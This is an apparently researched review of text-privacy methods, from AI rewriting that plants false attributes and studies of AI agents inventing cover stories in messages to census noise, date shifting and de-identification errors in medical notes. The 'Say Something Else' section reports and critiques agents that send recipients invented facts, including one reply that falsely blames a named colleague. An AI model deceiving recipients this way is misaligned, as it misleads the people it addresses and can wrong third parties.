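### Steering readers to a wrong answer

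Some systems are designed to mislead by inventing details. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) is meant for people who post under a pseudonym on sites such as Reddit and don't want strangers to work out their age, income or other attributes. The user or the software chooses a false value, such as "low income" for someone on a middle income. One language model then guesses the real one and explains its reasoning. If the guess is correct, a second model uses that reasoning to rewrite the post so that it suggests the false value. The cycle repeats until the guess is wrong or the system reaches a limit.

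On 525 synthetic conversations, *IncogniText* reduced correct guesses from 71.2% to 7.2%, averaged over eight attributes. The method by Staab and colleagues, which removes or blurs clues instead of planting new ones, reduced them to 43.2%. On 196 real Reddit examples, correct guesses fell from 73.0% to 12.8% with *IncogniText* and to 40.8% with the other method.

Frikha and colleagues report that *IncogniText* removed at least 90% of the original leakage for every attribute except income. For gender, that implies that at most about 10% of guesses were right, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The system was therefore leading the guesser to wrong answers, not just leaving it uncertain.

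A language model that rated the usefulness of the edited posts gave *IncogniText* 92.2 out of 100 and the method by Staab and colleagues 98.8, partly because it treated the planted clues as hallucinations (unsupported inventions). Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants these changes and that fooling the attacker requires them. That is a reasonable answer for someone hiding from strangers on a forum, but it would not be for a social worker's report or an interview transcript. Readers of those documents have a legitimate interest in the writer's circumstances, so it would be correct to treat the planted clues as hallucinations.

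### Telling hiding from misleading

A low rate of correct guesses can mean that observers are unsure or that they are confidently wrong. *Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) measures these outcomes separately. In one example, the post "We've been blessed with our first baby child" suggests that the writer is 25 to 30. Removing the reference to a first baby makes any age from 25 to 40 plausible. Changing the post to "Glad to have a child during my senior mid-term examination" also hides the writer's age, but it falsely suggests a student of 20 to 22.

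Their two measures compare what an observer can guess before and after reading a text. Both start with the min-entropy of the attribute, *H* = −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely value before reading.

- **Objective leakage** is *H* + log₂(the average true probability that the observer's best guess is right).
- **Confidence boost** is *H* + log₂(the average probability that the observer assigns to that guess).

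The units are bits. A value of zero means reading the text made no difference, and each extra bit means the observer became twice as likely to be right, or twice as confident.

If an attribute has two equally likely values, *H* = 1. If the observer is right 25% of the time after reading an edited text, leakage is 1 + log₂(0.25) = −1 bit. If the observer is still 80% confident, the confidence boost is 1 + log₂(0.8) = 0.68 bits. Paudel and colleagues call the result deception when leakage is low and confidence is high, and privacy when both are low.

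| Text | Observer is right | Observer's confidence | Objective leakage | Confidence boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Edited to hide | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Edited to mislead | 25% | 80% | −1 | 0.68 |

Negative leakage protects privacy only until an observer discovers that the edits are misleading, so it isn't necessarily better than zero leakage. Because there are only two possible values, the observer could then reverse every guess and be right 75% of the time, which is a leakage of about 0.6 bits.

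### What Paudel and colleagues found

The data were synthetic English conversations in the style of Reddit, labeled with each writer's income, gender, age and relationship status. Each attribute had 274 to 412 samples. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and GPT-4.1 edited the texts. Llama also acted as the observer, guessing each attribute and giving a confidence score from 0 to 1. To estimate what an observer could guess without reading a person's comments, the researchers grouped the conversations by topic and had a model guess from the topic alone. They calculated both measures for each topic from the share of correct guesses and the average confidence score, then averaged over the topics.

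Each model edited the texts under two prompts. The hiding prompt instructed it to generalize and not invent details. The misleading prompt instructed it to add subtle cues pointing to a different value, though also not to invent facts. Before any editing, the observer correctly guessed 57% of incomes, 89% of genders, 67% of ages and 74% of relationship statuses.

Objective leakage, in bits, changed as follows.

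| Attribute | Unedited | Llama, hiding | DeepSeek, hiding | GPT-4.1, hiding | Llama, misleading | DeepSeek, misleading | GPT-4.1, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.57 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −0.98 | −1.89 | −1.32 | −2.08 |
| Gender | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.89 | −0.38 | −1.71 |
| Age | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.51 | −1.24 | −0.36 | −0.86 |
| Relationship | 0.13 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −2.19 | −0.90 | −2.26 |

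The confidence boost, also in bits, followed a different pattern.

| Attribute | Unedited | Llama, hiding | DeepSeek, hiding | GPT-4.1, hiding | Llama, misleading | DeepSeek, misleading | GPT-4.1, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
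| Relationship | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The hiding prompt lowered both leakage and the observer's confidence for every model and attribute. Under the misleading prompt, leakage usually fell much further, but confidence barely changed with Llama and GPT-4.1. For gender, GPT-4.1's misleading edits cut the observer's accuracy to about a fifth of its earlier level, averaged over topics, while confidence stayed at 96%of its earlier level. DeepSeek was less effective at misleading the observer, as its edits reduced confidence significantly for income, gender and age.

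The paper sometimes claims more than its statistics support. It tests whether confidence fell, and in places it treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of a significant rise, when such a value shows only that the test did not demonstrate a fall. But for income, the p-values were 0.995 for Llama and 0.982 for GPT-4.1, so a test in the opposite direction would probably have detected a rise, though a very small one.

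A separate analysis covers only the writers whose attributes the observer had guessed correctly from the unedited text, and measures how confident it was when an edit made it guess wrong. For gender, the confidence boost on these mistakes was −0.04 to 0.01 after hiding and 0.15 to 0.23 after misleading. For relationship status, it was 0.15 to 0.20 after hiding and 0.49 to 0.54 after misleading, about the same as the 0.49 when the observer was right. This is the study's most direct evidence that the misleading edits replaced correct guesses with equally confident wrong ones.

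Paudel and colleagues conclude that the models can hide attributes without deceiving anyone if their instructions distinguish the two, but their figures give some reason for caution. In all 12 combinations of model and attribute, the *hiding* prompt reduced accuracy by more bits than it reduced confidence, so the observer became more overconfident or less underconfident. This may be partly because a language model's stated confidence doesn't change much whatever it reads. People's confidence might respond differently, but the study didn't test people.

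The similarity scores would not have helped anyone spot the misleading edits. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the misleading text had a higher embedding similarity to the original than the text that hid details. Inserting a small false cue can change fewer words than carefully generalizing the original detail.

### Invented details in everyday messages

In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing private facts with invented ones, which they call pseudonymization. They studied AI agents that write messages for people, for instance to a manager who wants to know why an employee needs time off. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 792 scenarios. Each model followed one of four strategies: no protection, suppression, generalization, or pseudonymization.

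After the first reply, another model played the recipient and asked up to two natural follow-up questions. An adversary model then read the whole conversation and guessed the private facts, scoring 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for the right category and 0 otherwise. Another model rated whether the user had achieved their goal and whether the recipient had what they needed. The combined score for each conversation was (1 − leakage) × utility. A covertness score from 1 to 5 measured how little the user seemed to be hiding or making up.

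| Strategy | Leakage | Utility | Combined score | Covertness | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.294 | 0.952 | 0.694 | 4.41 | 6.2 points |
| Suppression | 0.165 | 0.824 | 0.730 | 3.64 | 8.3 points |
| Generalization | 0.237 | 0.806 | 0.664 | 3.41 | 11.8 points |
| Invented details | 0.216 | 0.938 | 0.764 | 4.35 | 3.9 points |

Invented details had the highest combined score and rarely looked evasive. Xiao and colleagues explain that vague answers invite further questions, and that the models tended to drift back toward the truth when questioned. A complete cover story gives the recipient no reason to ask. This seems a plausible explanation for the last column, and it shows why testing only a single message can be misleading.

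However, suppression leaked less than invention, so invention's lead comes entirely from its higher utility. The model that rated utility was given the user's goal, the recipient's needs and the conversation, but not the true facts. It could therefore give full marks to a reply that satisfied the recipient with false information. One of the study's prompts gives "My base is $89,000" as an example of a good invented answer. If a lender had asked the question, a false salary would satisfy the lender without telling them what the user earns.

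The study also tested unusually weak versions of suppression and generalization. The suppression prompt banned phrases such as "I'd rather keep that private", and the generalization prompt told the model not to explain that it was being vague. In the paper's main example, the suppressing model answers a question about trouble at work by talking about new coffee machines, which unsurprisingly looked evasive. The study compares invention with dodging the question and leaves out plain refusal, the closest conversational equivalent to a visible redaction.

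Invention wasn't best everywhere. Suppression scored higher, 0.783 to 0.716, when the recipient was a peer and the main risk was social embarrassment. It was also very slightly ahead overall, 0.832 to 0.830, when privacy had 70% of the weight in a simple average.

### The "disclosure management" defense

Xiao and colleagues expect the objection that their method is deception, and answer that it is better understood as "disclosure management", in which users control what others learn about their lives and recipients still get everything they need to act. They compare it to ordinary tact, such as telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning a therapy session.

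That comparison supports generalization but not invention. A therapy session is a personal appointment, so a manager who is told "personal appointment" believes something true. In the paper's example of an invented reply, the employee is "attending a professional training session", which is false. According to the paper, the manager needs only to approve the time off and arrange cover. But a manager may count training as paid working time, or expect the employee to share what she learned, so the false reason could change the manager's decision in a way that the vague but true one would not.

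Their better comparison is a tenant fleeing domestic violence who tells a landlord "I'm relocating for work." That may well be false, but few people would blame her, because she is in danger. A justified lie is still a lie, though, and her danger is no reason to excuse inventing a replacement for every detail that someone would prefer to keep private.

The paper limits the method to the user's own attributes and rules out making up information about the world. The example in its appendix breaks both limits. A user's partner asks about a colleague, James Peterson, whom the firm has disciplined for disclosing confidential project details. The invented reply begins, "You mixed up the names", and says that a Michael Torres left a draft memo in a printer tray and received a verbal reminder. The private facts are about Peterson, not the user. The partner had the right name and now thinks she was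 wrong, and if anyone called Michael Torres works at the firm, the message accuses him of something he didn't do.

The generalizing model's reply in the same scenario mentioned a confidentiality problem and disciplinary procedures without naming anyone. It received the same perfect scores for privacy and utility, but scored 3 out of 5 for covertness, compared with 5 for the other reply. One could object that the reply partly confirms the partner's guess about Peterson. A plain "I can't discuss a colleague's disciplinary case" would have avoided that, but the prompts ruled it out.

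Xiao and colleagues also consider whether routine invention would erode trust in messages that AI agents write. They reply that suppression and generalization raise the same concern and haven't undermined communication. But a recipient who knows that agents leave things out can still rely on what they do say. If agents commonly invent reasons, the recipient can't rely on a specific reason from anyone, including people telling the truth.

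Finally, the study excludes medical settings where a diagnosis affects treatment, legal proceedings that require truthful disclosure, and cases where false information could endanger others. These sensible exclusions cover many uses of medical notes and court files, so the study's results don't support inventing clinical findings or evidence in such records. They also don't count against using a false surname in research notes, since the researcher doesn't need the real one.

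### What the GDPR supports

Xiao and colleagues cite the GDPR's definition of pseudonymization, Article 4(5), as recognition that their method is legitimate. That definition concerns whether someone can connect data to a person without a separately stored key. "Employee 4417 has a therapy appointment" could meet it, because the fact is true and the code hides whose appointment it is. With the invented message, the manager knows who is asking for time off and receives a false fact about her. The definition does not support telling a recipient something untrue about a person they can identify.

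The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), however, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It also requires reasonable steps to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose of the processing. If the manager records the absence as training, the employer holds inaccurate data about an identifiable employee.

The employee hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the duty falls on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process the data. For the absence record, that is the employer. A private message to a partner may fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities. The principle is a reason to doubt that European data protection law endorses invented facts, but it doesn't forbid every white lie.

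For medical records, the accuracy principle's reference to purpose matters most. Suppose a hospital gives researchers pseudonymized notes for a study of drug doses and keeps the originals. A false surname is probably compatible with the principle, because the study doesn't use surnames, while a false dose is not. But if the notes are truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to them, so its accuracy principle doesn't protect researchers from a false dose.

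## Shifted dates, noisy statistics and synthetic records

Publishers of large datasets sometimes include entries they know to be false. A hospital may change the date of every admission, or a statistical agency may add people to one neighborhood and remove them from another. Like a false surname in research notes, these entries can be harmless, because the publisher intends the data to be true in some other respect, such as the time between two events or the total for a county. The data misrepresent their source when someone uses or labels them at a level of detail the publisher did not design them to support.

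### Shifted dates in a hospital database

MIMIC-IV is a research database of patients from a Boston hospital. To hide when each patient was treated, its developers moved all of that patient's dates into the future by the same random number of days. PhysioNet, the site that distributes the database, explains that two measurements taken four hours apart are still four hours apart after the shift. But two patients with shifted admission dates in 2130 were not necessarily admitted in the same year.

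A researcher can therefore study how long patients stayed or how soon they received a drug after a test, but she can't find out whether two patients were on a ward together, which she would need to trace an outbreak, or whether deaths fell in the month after a new policy began. A random shift also changes the day of the week unless it is a whole number of weeks, so a comparison of weekend and weekday admissions could be meaningless.

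The MIMIC database gives the approximate real year. In an example from its documentation, a patient's shifted year of 2153 stands for 2008, 2009 or 2010, so an admission in 2154 was between 2009 and 2011. Researchers can use this to compare periods several years apart, but not consecutive years.

If a patient was over 89 in that reference year, the database gives their age as 91, whether they were 90 or 102. A researcher who didn't know this rule would find a surprising number of 91-year-olds and calculate the wrong average age for the oldest patients. Recording the age as "90 or older" would protect these patients equally well without looking like an exact age.

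Readers can tell that a hospital admission date in 2153 isn't real. Many other hospitals shift dates by a year or less, so the new dates look plausible. If software moved an admission from June 2019 to April 2020, a reader could easily think the patient was treated during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The census files with the wrong ages

A more serious error went unnoticed for years in US census data. The Census Bureau publishes both tables of totals and public-use files, which are samples of individual records with names removed and some details altered. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010) compared the two in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*.

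For the 2000 census, population estimates from the public-use file were within 1.5% of the published counts for each sex at every age up to 64, but diverged sharply from 65. The published count of women aged 65 was 1,079,328, while the file implied only 895,052, 17% fewer. The file's estimates were also too high for men aged 65 and for women in their early 70s and early 80s. Ordinary sampling error could not explain gaps of this size.

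The researchers found the same problem in the annual American Community Survey for 2003 to 2006. In 2003 and 2004, the public-use files contained only about 85% of the women aged 65 and 66, and so showed more men than women at those ages. The files for 2001, 2002, 2007 and 2008 closely matched the tables.

A third survey, the Current Population Survey, had no published totals to compare against, so the researchers used the ratio of men to women. At ages 62 to 64 there were about nine men for every ten women, in line with the other survey. At 65 and 66 the ratio should have fallen slightly, because men die younger, but from 2004 it was much too high.

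Alexander and colleagues concluded that the Bureau had misapplied a method for protecting privacy and given many older people the wrong age or sex. This distorted other findings that depend on age:

- **Work.** The 2000 file understated how many people aged 65 were in the labor force and overstated it for women in their 70s and older and for men over 75. A researcher could conclude that more people stopped work at 65, and more worked into old age, than really did.
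- **Marriage.** In the 2006 file, unusually few women aged 65 were married and unusually many aged 68 were. In the unaffected 2007 file, the rate declined steadily with age. The women still listed as 65 in 2006 were therefore not typical of women that age.

Thousands of researchers had used the files. Pollsters use such files to weight their surveys, and the Social Security Administration uses census records in its simulations. Alexander and colleagues did not measure how far the errors had spread.

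Before releasing the 2000 files, the Bureau considered grouping ages over 65. Researchers objected, and one wrote that grouping would be "disastrous" for studies of the oldest people. The Bureau kept single years of age, but for people aged 65 and over, the data were accurate only for the group as a whole. The exact-looking ages misled people, when grouping would only have withheld some detail.

After the researchers alerted the Bureau in 2008, it added a note to the 2000 documentation about "some abnormal ratios" of men to women aged 65 and over. It added a similar note for the American Community Survey in April 2009. Alexander and colleagues objected that many users would not see the notes, and that the wording made a general problem with ages sound like a narrow one about sex ratios. They acknowledged that they may have encouraged this emphasis by stressing sex ratios in their report to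 the Bureau. The Bureau released corrected data for 2006 but refused to reissue the 2000 files or name the faulty technique, because it thought either step could weaken the privacy protection.

IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files*, a notice from a data archive, summarizes what the Census Bureau later said about the Current Population Survey. The Bureau began altering ages in August 2002, and the changes affected its own reports as well as the public files. It decided not to reissue 147 files because most estimates of income and poverty had changed little, but it offered researchers access to the real ages in secure data centers. The small differences are a reasonable defense of the poverty figures, but they don't help someone who has already used the files to study retirement or widowhood year by year.

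### Adding noise to a count

The Bureau could not fully explain its mistake without revealing how it protected people. Differential privacy largely avoids this difficulty, because an agency can publish everything about the method except the random numbers it used. A method *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*. In other words, including one person can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy-loss budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection.

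Suppose 12 people in a village have diabetes and an agency chooses ε = 0.5. A standard method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The average error is two people, and about 5% of errors exceed six. If the noise is +2, the agency publishes 14.

- With a true count of 12, the probability density at 14 is ¼ × e^(−2/2) = 0.092.
- If one patient were missing from the data, the true count would be 11 and the density would be ¼ × e^(−3/2) = 0.056.
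- The first figure is 1.65 times the second, which is exactly e^0.5, the most the guarantee allows.

Someone who sees "14" therefore learns little about whether any particular villager has diabetes.

The count for one village has a standard error of 2.8 people, or 24%. Across 100 such villages with 1,200 patients in total, the errors partly cancel out, and the standard error of the total is 28 people, or 2.4%. The total is useful even though most of the village counts are wrong.

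Noise can also produce a negative count. If the agency replaces negative numbers with zero, a village with no diabetes patients will have a published count that averages 1. The errors then no longer cancel out, and a hundred such villages would appear to have about 100 patients in total.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

The Bureau adopted a more elaborate form of this method for the 2020 census. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) traces the decision to a 2003 proof that someone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct its individual records. The Bureau's tests later suggested that its 2010 data were vulnerable to such reconstruction.

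Many researchers opposed the change. Early critics, including the population researcher Steven Ruggles and his coauthors, argued that the Bureau had no right to take the public's data away. Ruggles and David Van Riper later rejected the premise that the Bureau needed to modernize its protections. Other critics warned that the noise would distort voting districts, and Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the change.

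The Census Bureau argued in its defense that the errors are small where accuracy matters most. Its *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2023) gives results from simulations with 2010 data.

| Area | Average error in total population | Middle 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Census blocks | 4.9 people | −11 to +10 |
| Towns and similar places | 2.7 people | −6 to +6 |
| Counties | 1.8 people | −4 to +4 |

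State totals contain no added noise. The Bureau found that the noise in block counts was about as large as other census errors, such as counting people in the wrong block. It acknowledges that removing negative numbers tends to raise small counts and lower large ones, and it tells users to combine blocks instead of relying on single ones. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes an extreme case, a block with only one home.

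The Bureau measured the error in its test results against the confidential 2010 records, but outsiders had only the published 2010 figures, which the Bureau had already altered by swapping unusual households with others nearby. It had used such methods since 1990, but boyd and Sarathy found that many users seemed unaware of them and treated the published figures as "ground truth". Some of the error that critics attributed to the new system may therefore have come from the old one.

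In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) defend their own comparison, which had found effects on redistricting. They argue that researchers can evaluate a policy without perfect data, and that the 2010 swaps did not change any block's total population. This is a good answer for population totals but a weaker one for counts by race, which swapping could change.

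The Bureau converted the noisy results into whole, nonnegative counts because its other software required records of individual people and because fractional or negative counts would have alarmed lawyers and judges. The converted counts added to the confusion, since they look like an exact head count. According to boyd and Sarathy, the conversion caused most of the quality problems that outside evaluators found.

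The Bureau advises against using data for single blocks, so a planner who reads that advice and still plans a school bus route from one block's count has misused the data. But a bare "14" in a table looks exact, and many people will see the table without the advice. A margin of error beside the number would be harder to miss. The swapped data from 2010 were worse in this respect because the Bureau kept the details of the swapping secret, so even a careful reader could not judge how much it had affected a figure.

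In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned added noise from new statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping, the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data but does not affect the published 2020 results.

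A range such as "10 to 19" is true, but the change has drawbacks. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the data specialist Beth Jarosz warns that the Bureau may be unable to publish figures for some very small counties. John Abowd, who led the 2020 system, expects most political mapmakers to find the new data unusable. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, reports that the Bureau has already indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey. The order may also weaken privacy. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that it moves protection back toward the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient.

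### Synthetic records

The patients in synthetic records are invented, so only the collection as a whole can be true to the source. It must preserve the relationships between variables as well as the totals. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a heart condition, and the same 100 take a particular drug. If a model reproduced both totals but not the link between them, only about ten synthetic patients would have the condition and take the drug. A researcher would conclude that the two are unrelated.

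A language model would probably learn a link that appears in 100 records, but rare conditions are harder. For example, four patients might have a rare muscle disease and all react badly to an anesthetic, while thousands of patients with more common muscle diseases tolerate it. The model might leave the rare disease out of its synthetic records, or copy the four real patients closely enough to expose them. It might also invent patients who have the rare disease and tolerate the anesthetic, which could lead a doctor to think the drug is safe for people with that disease.

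Differential privacy prevents close copying, but it also limits what the data can reveal about small groups. For a group of *k* people, the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1 and four patients, it is e^0.4, or about 1.5. Including those four patients in the source then makes any given synthetic dataset at most 1.5 times as likely, so the dataset can't provide much evidence about their disease. For 4,000 patients the factor is e^400, which is too large to be a practical limit. Raising ε to 1 increases the factor for the four patients to about 55, but weakens everyone's protection.

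A newer model might avoid the contradiction that GPT-2 wrote into one of Xin and colleagues' synthetic patient descriptions, but it could not remove this limit. It might describe the reaction correctly if its earlier training data included medical literature on the disease, but the record would then reflect that literature rather than what happened at this hospital.

Readers can tell from a label such as "synthetic data based on 10,000 patients" that the patients are invented, but not which conclusions are safe to draw. A more useful label would list the relationships that the developer had checked against the source and the groups that were too small to reproduce. For a rare disease, a researcher could use the synthetic records to write and test the analysis software, then ask the hospital to run it on the real records.

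## Errors in de-identified medical notes

The de-identified notes that a hospital shares describe real patients, so a wrong edit puts an error in a patient's record. Most studies of these notes count the identifiers that software fails to remove. A smaller number, mostly from 2025 and 2026, also examine the medical content that the software removes or invents.

### Scan and pathology reports from Oxford

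*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine systems on 3,650 records from Oxford's public hospitals. The records were 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 pathology reports and 1,650 requests and reports for scans, mainly of the shoulder, arm and hand. Two clinicians marked the identifiers in every record, and these identifiers made up 3.65% of the words. Four of the systems were built for de-identification, and the other five were general language models given written instructions and up to ten worked examples. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five language models.

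The table gives results for seven of the systems. The clinician's figures come from comparing one annotator with another.

| System | Identifiers removed (recall) | Removed words that were identifiers (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| AnonCAT, trained on local records | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 85.6% |
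| Phi-3-mini | 90.4% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 90.5% | 2.1% |

About one in eight of the words GPT-4 removed was not an identifier. Llama-3-8B missed almost no identifiers, but 12 of every 13 words it removed should have stayed. That figure may exaggerate the damage, because its edited records differed from the originals by only 71 characters on average, compared with 67 for the clinicians' redactions. But when Kuo and colleagues read samples of the output, they confirmed that Llama and Phi had removed diagnoses and symptoms. GPT-3.5 also removed diagnoses when given few or no examples.

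Gemma invented text in every output that was read. It added a medical history ("prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back"), translated passages into other languages, and wrote in one patient's note that "she'll have an appointment to see her Dr tomorrow". With five or fewer examples, Phi and Llama sometimes added comments about the task or long strings of punctuation.

Kuo and colleagues saw no invented text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the four de-identification systems, but they read only 50 outputs for each setting. If a model invented text in one record in 20, a random sample of 50 would include no such records about 8% of the time, rising to 95% of the time if the rate were one in 1,000.

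Results also varied with the type of record. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.949 on general pathology reports but 0.672 on limb X-ray reports. The pathology reports follow a template, while the X-ray reports are free text and contain many fractures named after people, such as Colles' fracture of the wrist. Adapting a system to local records can improve some results and worsen others. Training AnonCAT on 365 Oxford records raised its recall for phone numbers from 24% to 99% but lowered its recall for names from 98% to 79%.

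Only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients or their relatives. Almost all the rest were staff names, so the study provides little evidence about how well these systems protect patients' names.

### Emergency notes from Bordeaux

In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) trained three language models on triage nurses' notes from a Bordeaux emergency department and tested them on 3,000 randomly chosen notes, 935 of which contained at least one identifier. The best model, Mistral 7B, had an F1 score of 0.9673 and removed every identifier from all but 63 of the 935. It left a patient's name in one note and a doctor's name in three. It missed places more often, leaving the name of a hospital or other care facility in 31 notes.

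Mistral either rewrites a note with markers in place of the identifiers or, if it finds none, returns the single word "ANONYMOUS". The second option is sensible because it lets the hospital keep the original wording of a note that needs no editing. But if the model returns "ANONYMOUS" for a note that contains identifiers, they all stay in. This error accounted for 29 of the 63 failures.

The researchers checked for unwanted changes with BLEU, a word-overlap score. It stayed above 0.9864 after the fifth round of training, and they concluded that the model had not significantly altered the text. Such a high score is much weaker evidence that the clinical meaning survived than that the model avoided wholesale invention. It is good evidence of the latter, since BLEU was below 0.1 when Gemma invented text in Oxford.

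The Bordeaux notes averaged 439 characters, or roughly 75 words. If a model dropped one word from the middle of a 75-word note and copied the rest exactly, BLEU would be about 0.966. An average of 0.9864 is therefore possible even if two notes in five have lost a word, and in French that word could be the "pas" in "pas de fièvre" (no fever). Nothing in the study suggests that Mistral did this, but Dorémus and colleagues would have had to compare the clinical statements in the two versions to rule it out.

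### How often a wrong removal matters

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) assessed the medical importance of text that software wrongly removed from 204 rheumatology referral letters in Alberta and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston hospital database. For each system, they drew 500 wrong removals at random. A computer scientist and a physician decided which of these changed clinically relevant information, and physicians then rated how serious the changes were.

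The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share found in the sample by the system's total wrong removals and dividing by the number of documents.

| Documents | System | All wrong removals | Clinically relevant, of 500 | Relevant removals per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 18,485 | 22 | 4.0 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 4.1 |
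| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 89 | 2.1 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 13.9 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 4.3 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 252 | 12.6 |

Llama probably did the least damage to the referral letters because it made so few wrong removals, although it looks worst in a comparison of only the samples of 500. Most of the other systems' mistakes on these letters were removing the names of doctors and clinics, which the study did not count as identifiers. The estimates count single words, so a lost phrase may count several times.

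Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the relevant changes as serious, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Examples included missing doses and the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking", which turns advice in a treatment plan into a description of a habit.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also tried to detect such losses automatically. An existing measure compares the disease codes that a model assigns to a note before and after editing. On the referral letters, its correlation with human judgment was −0.34, so notes that had lost more tended to score better. Their own measure, CIRE, uses a language model to compare short chunks of the two versions. Its correlation with human judgment was 0.78 on the letters but only 0.40 on the discharge summaries.

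Prompting a large general model to de-identify notes can lead to heavy over-redaction. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) reports a test in its appendix in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made 569 correct removals and 4,848 wrong ones, and missed 310 identifiers. The prompt told the model to mask rare diseases and their treatments, which made the loss of clinical information more likely. A rare disease can identify a patient, but it may also be the main thing a researcher needs to know.

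Training a model on similar notes improves de-identification. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), small BERT models trained on 1,000 MIMIC-III summaries reached 99% precision and recall, while a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 97% recall but only 75% precision. The identifiers in these summaries were software-generated replacements, which are probably more regular than real ones.

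### Diseases and drugs mistaken for names

Many diseases, tests and medical devices are named after people. *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada* lists Parkinson's disease, Homan's sign (a test for a blood clot in the leg) and the Apgar score (a check on newborn babies) as terms that software may mistake for people's names. The program in that study came with a list of about 25 such terms to protect, and the researchers added 600 more. Without such a list, a tool could turn "Foley catheter" into "[NAME] catheter", and the reader would no longer know which type of catheter the patient had.

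*Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes. The researchers acknowledge that software may do better on synthetic notes than on real ones. They marked 6,747 clinical details that their tool, also called Morpheus, was supposed to leave unchanged, and counted how many it changed. The figures for drug names follow from the paper's totals.

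| Detail | Number | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Terms named after people | 177 | 19.8% |
| Drug names | 1,849 | 5.8% |
| Measurements | 649 | 2.3% |
| Laboratory values | 953 | 1.7% |
| Abbreviations | 554 | 1.4% |
| Procedures | 737 | 0.7% |
| Diagnoses | 993 | 0.1% |

Morpheus changed 2.8% of the details overall, but it changed one in five of the terms named after people. A hospital that saw only the overall rate would not know this. All the drug names Morpheus changed were in Latin letters, which stand out in Greek text and make a drug look like a foreign name.

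Morpheus replaces what it removes with invented names, without marking the change. It can replace a drug's name with that of a person or street, or change the surname in a disease's name, as when "Parkinson's disease" became "Marsh's disease" in the surrogate clinic letter. Rorris and colleagues point out that the tool never replaces one drug with another, so the mistake removes a fact instead of substituting a false one. That is true of the individual sentence, but a researcher counting patients on the drug would wrongly count a patient whose drug name was replaced as not taking it.

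### Numbers, ages and dates

Codes and measurements can also look like identifiers. In an example from the Ontario study, "G2P1A1" records two pregnancies, one birth and one abortion, but it has the same pattern as a Canadian postal code. "C6C7T1", which refers to bones in the neck and upper back, has that pattern too. A tool that masks these codes removes a pregnancy history or the location of an injury. In the Greek notes, Morpheus changed 16 of 953 laboratory values.

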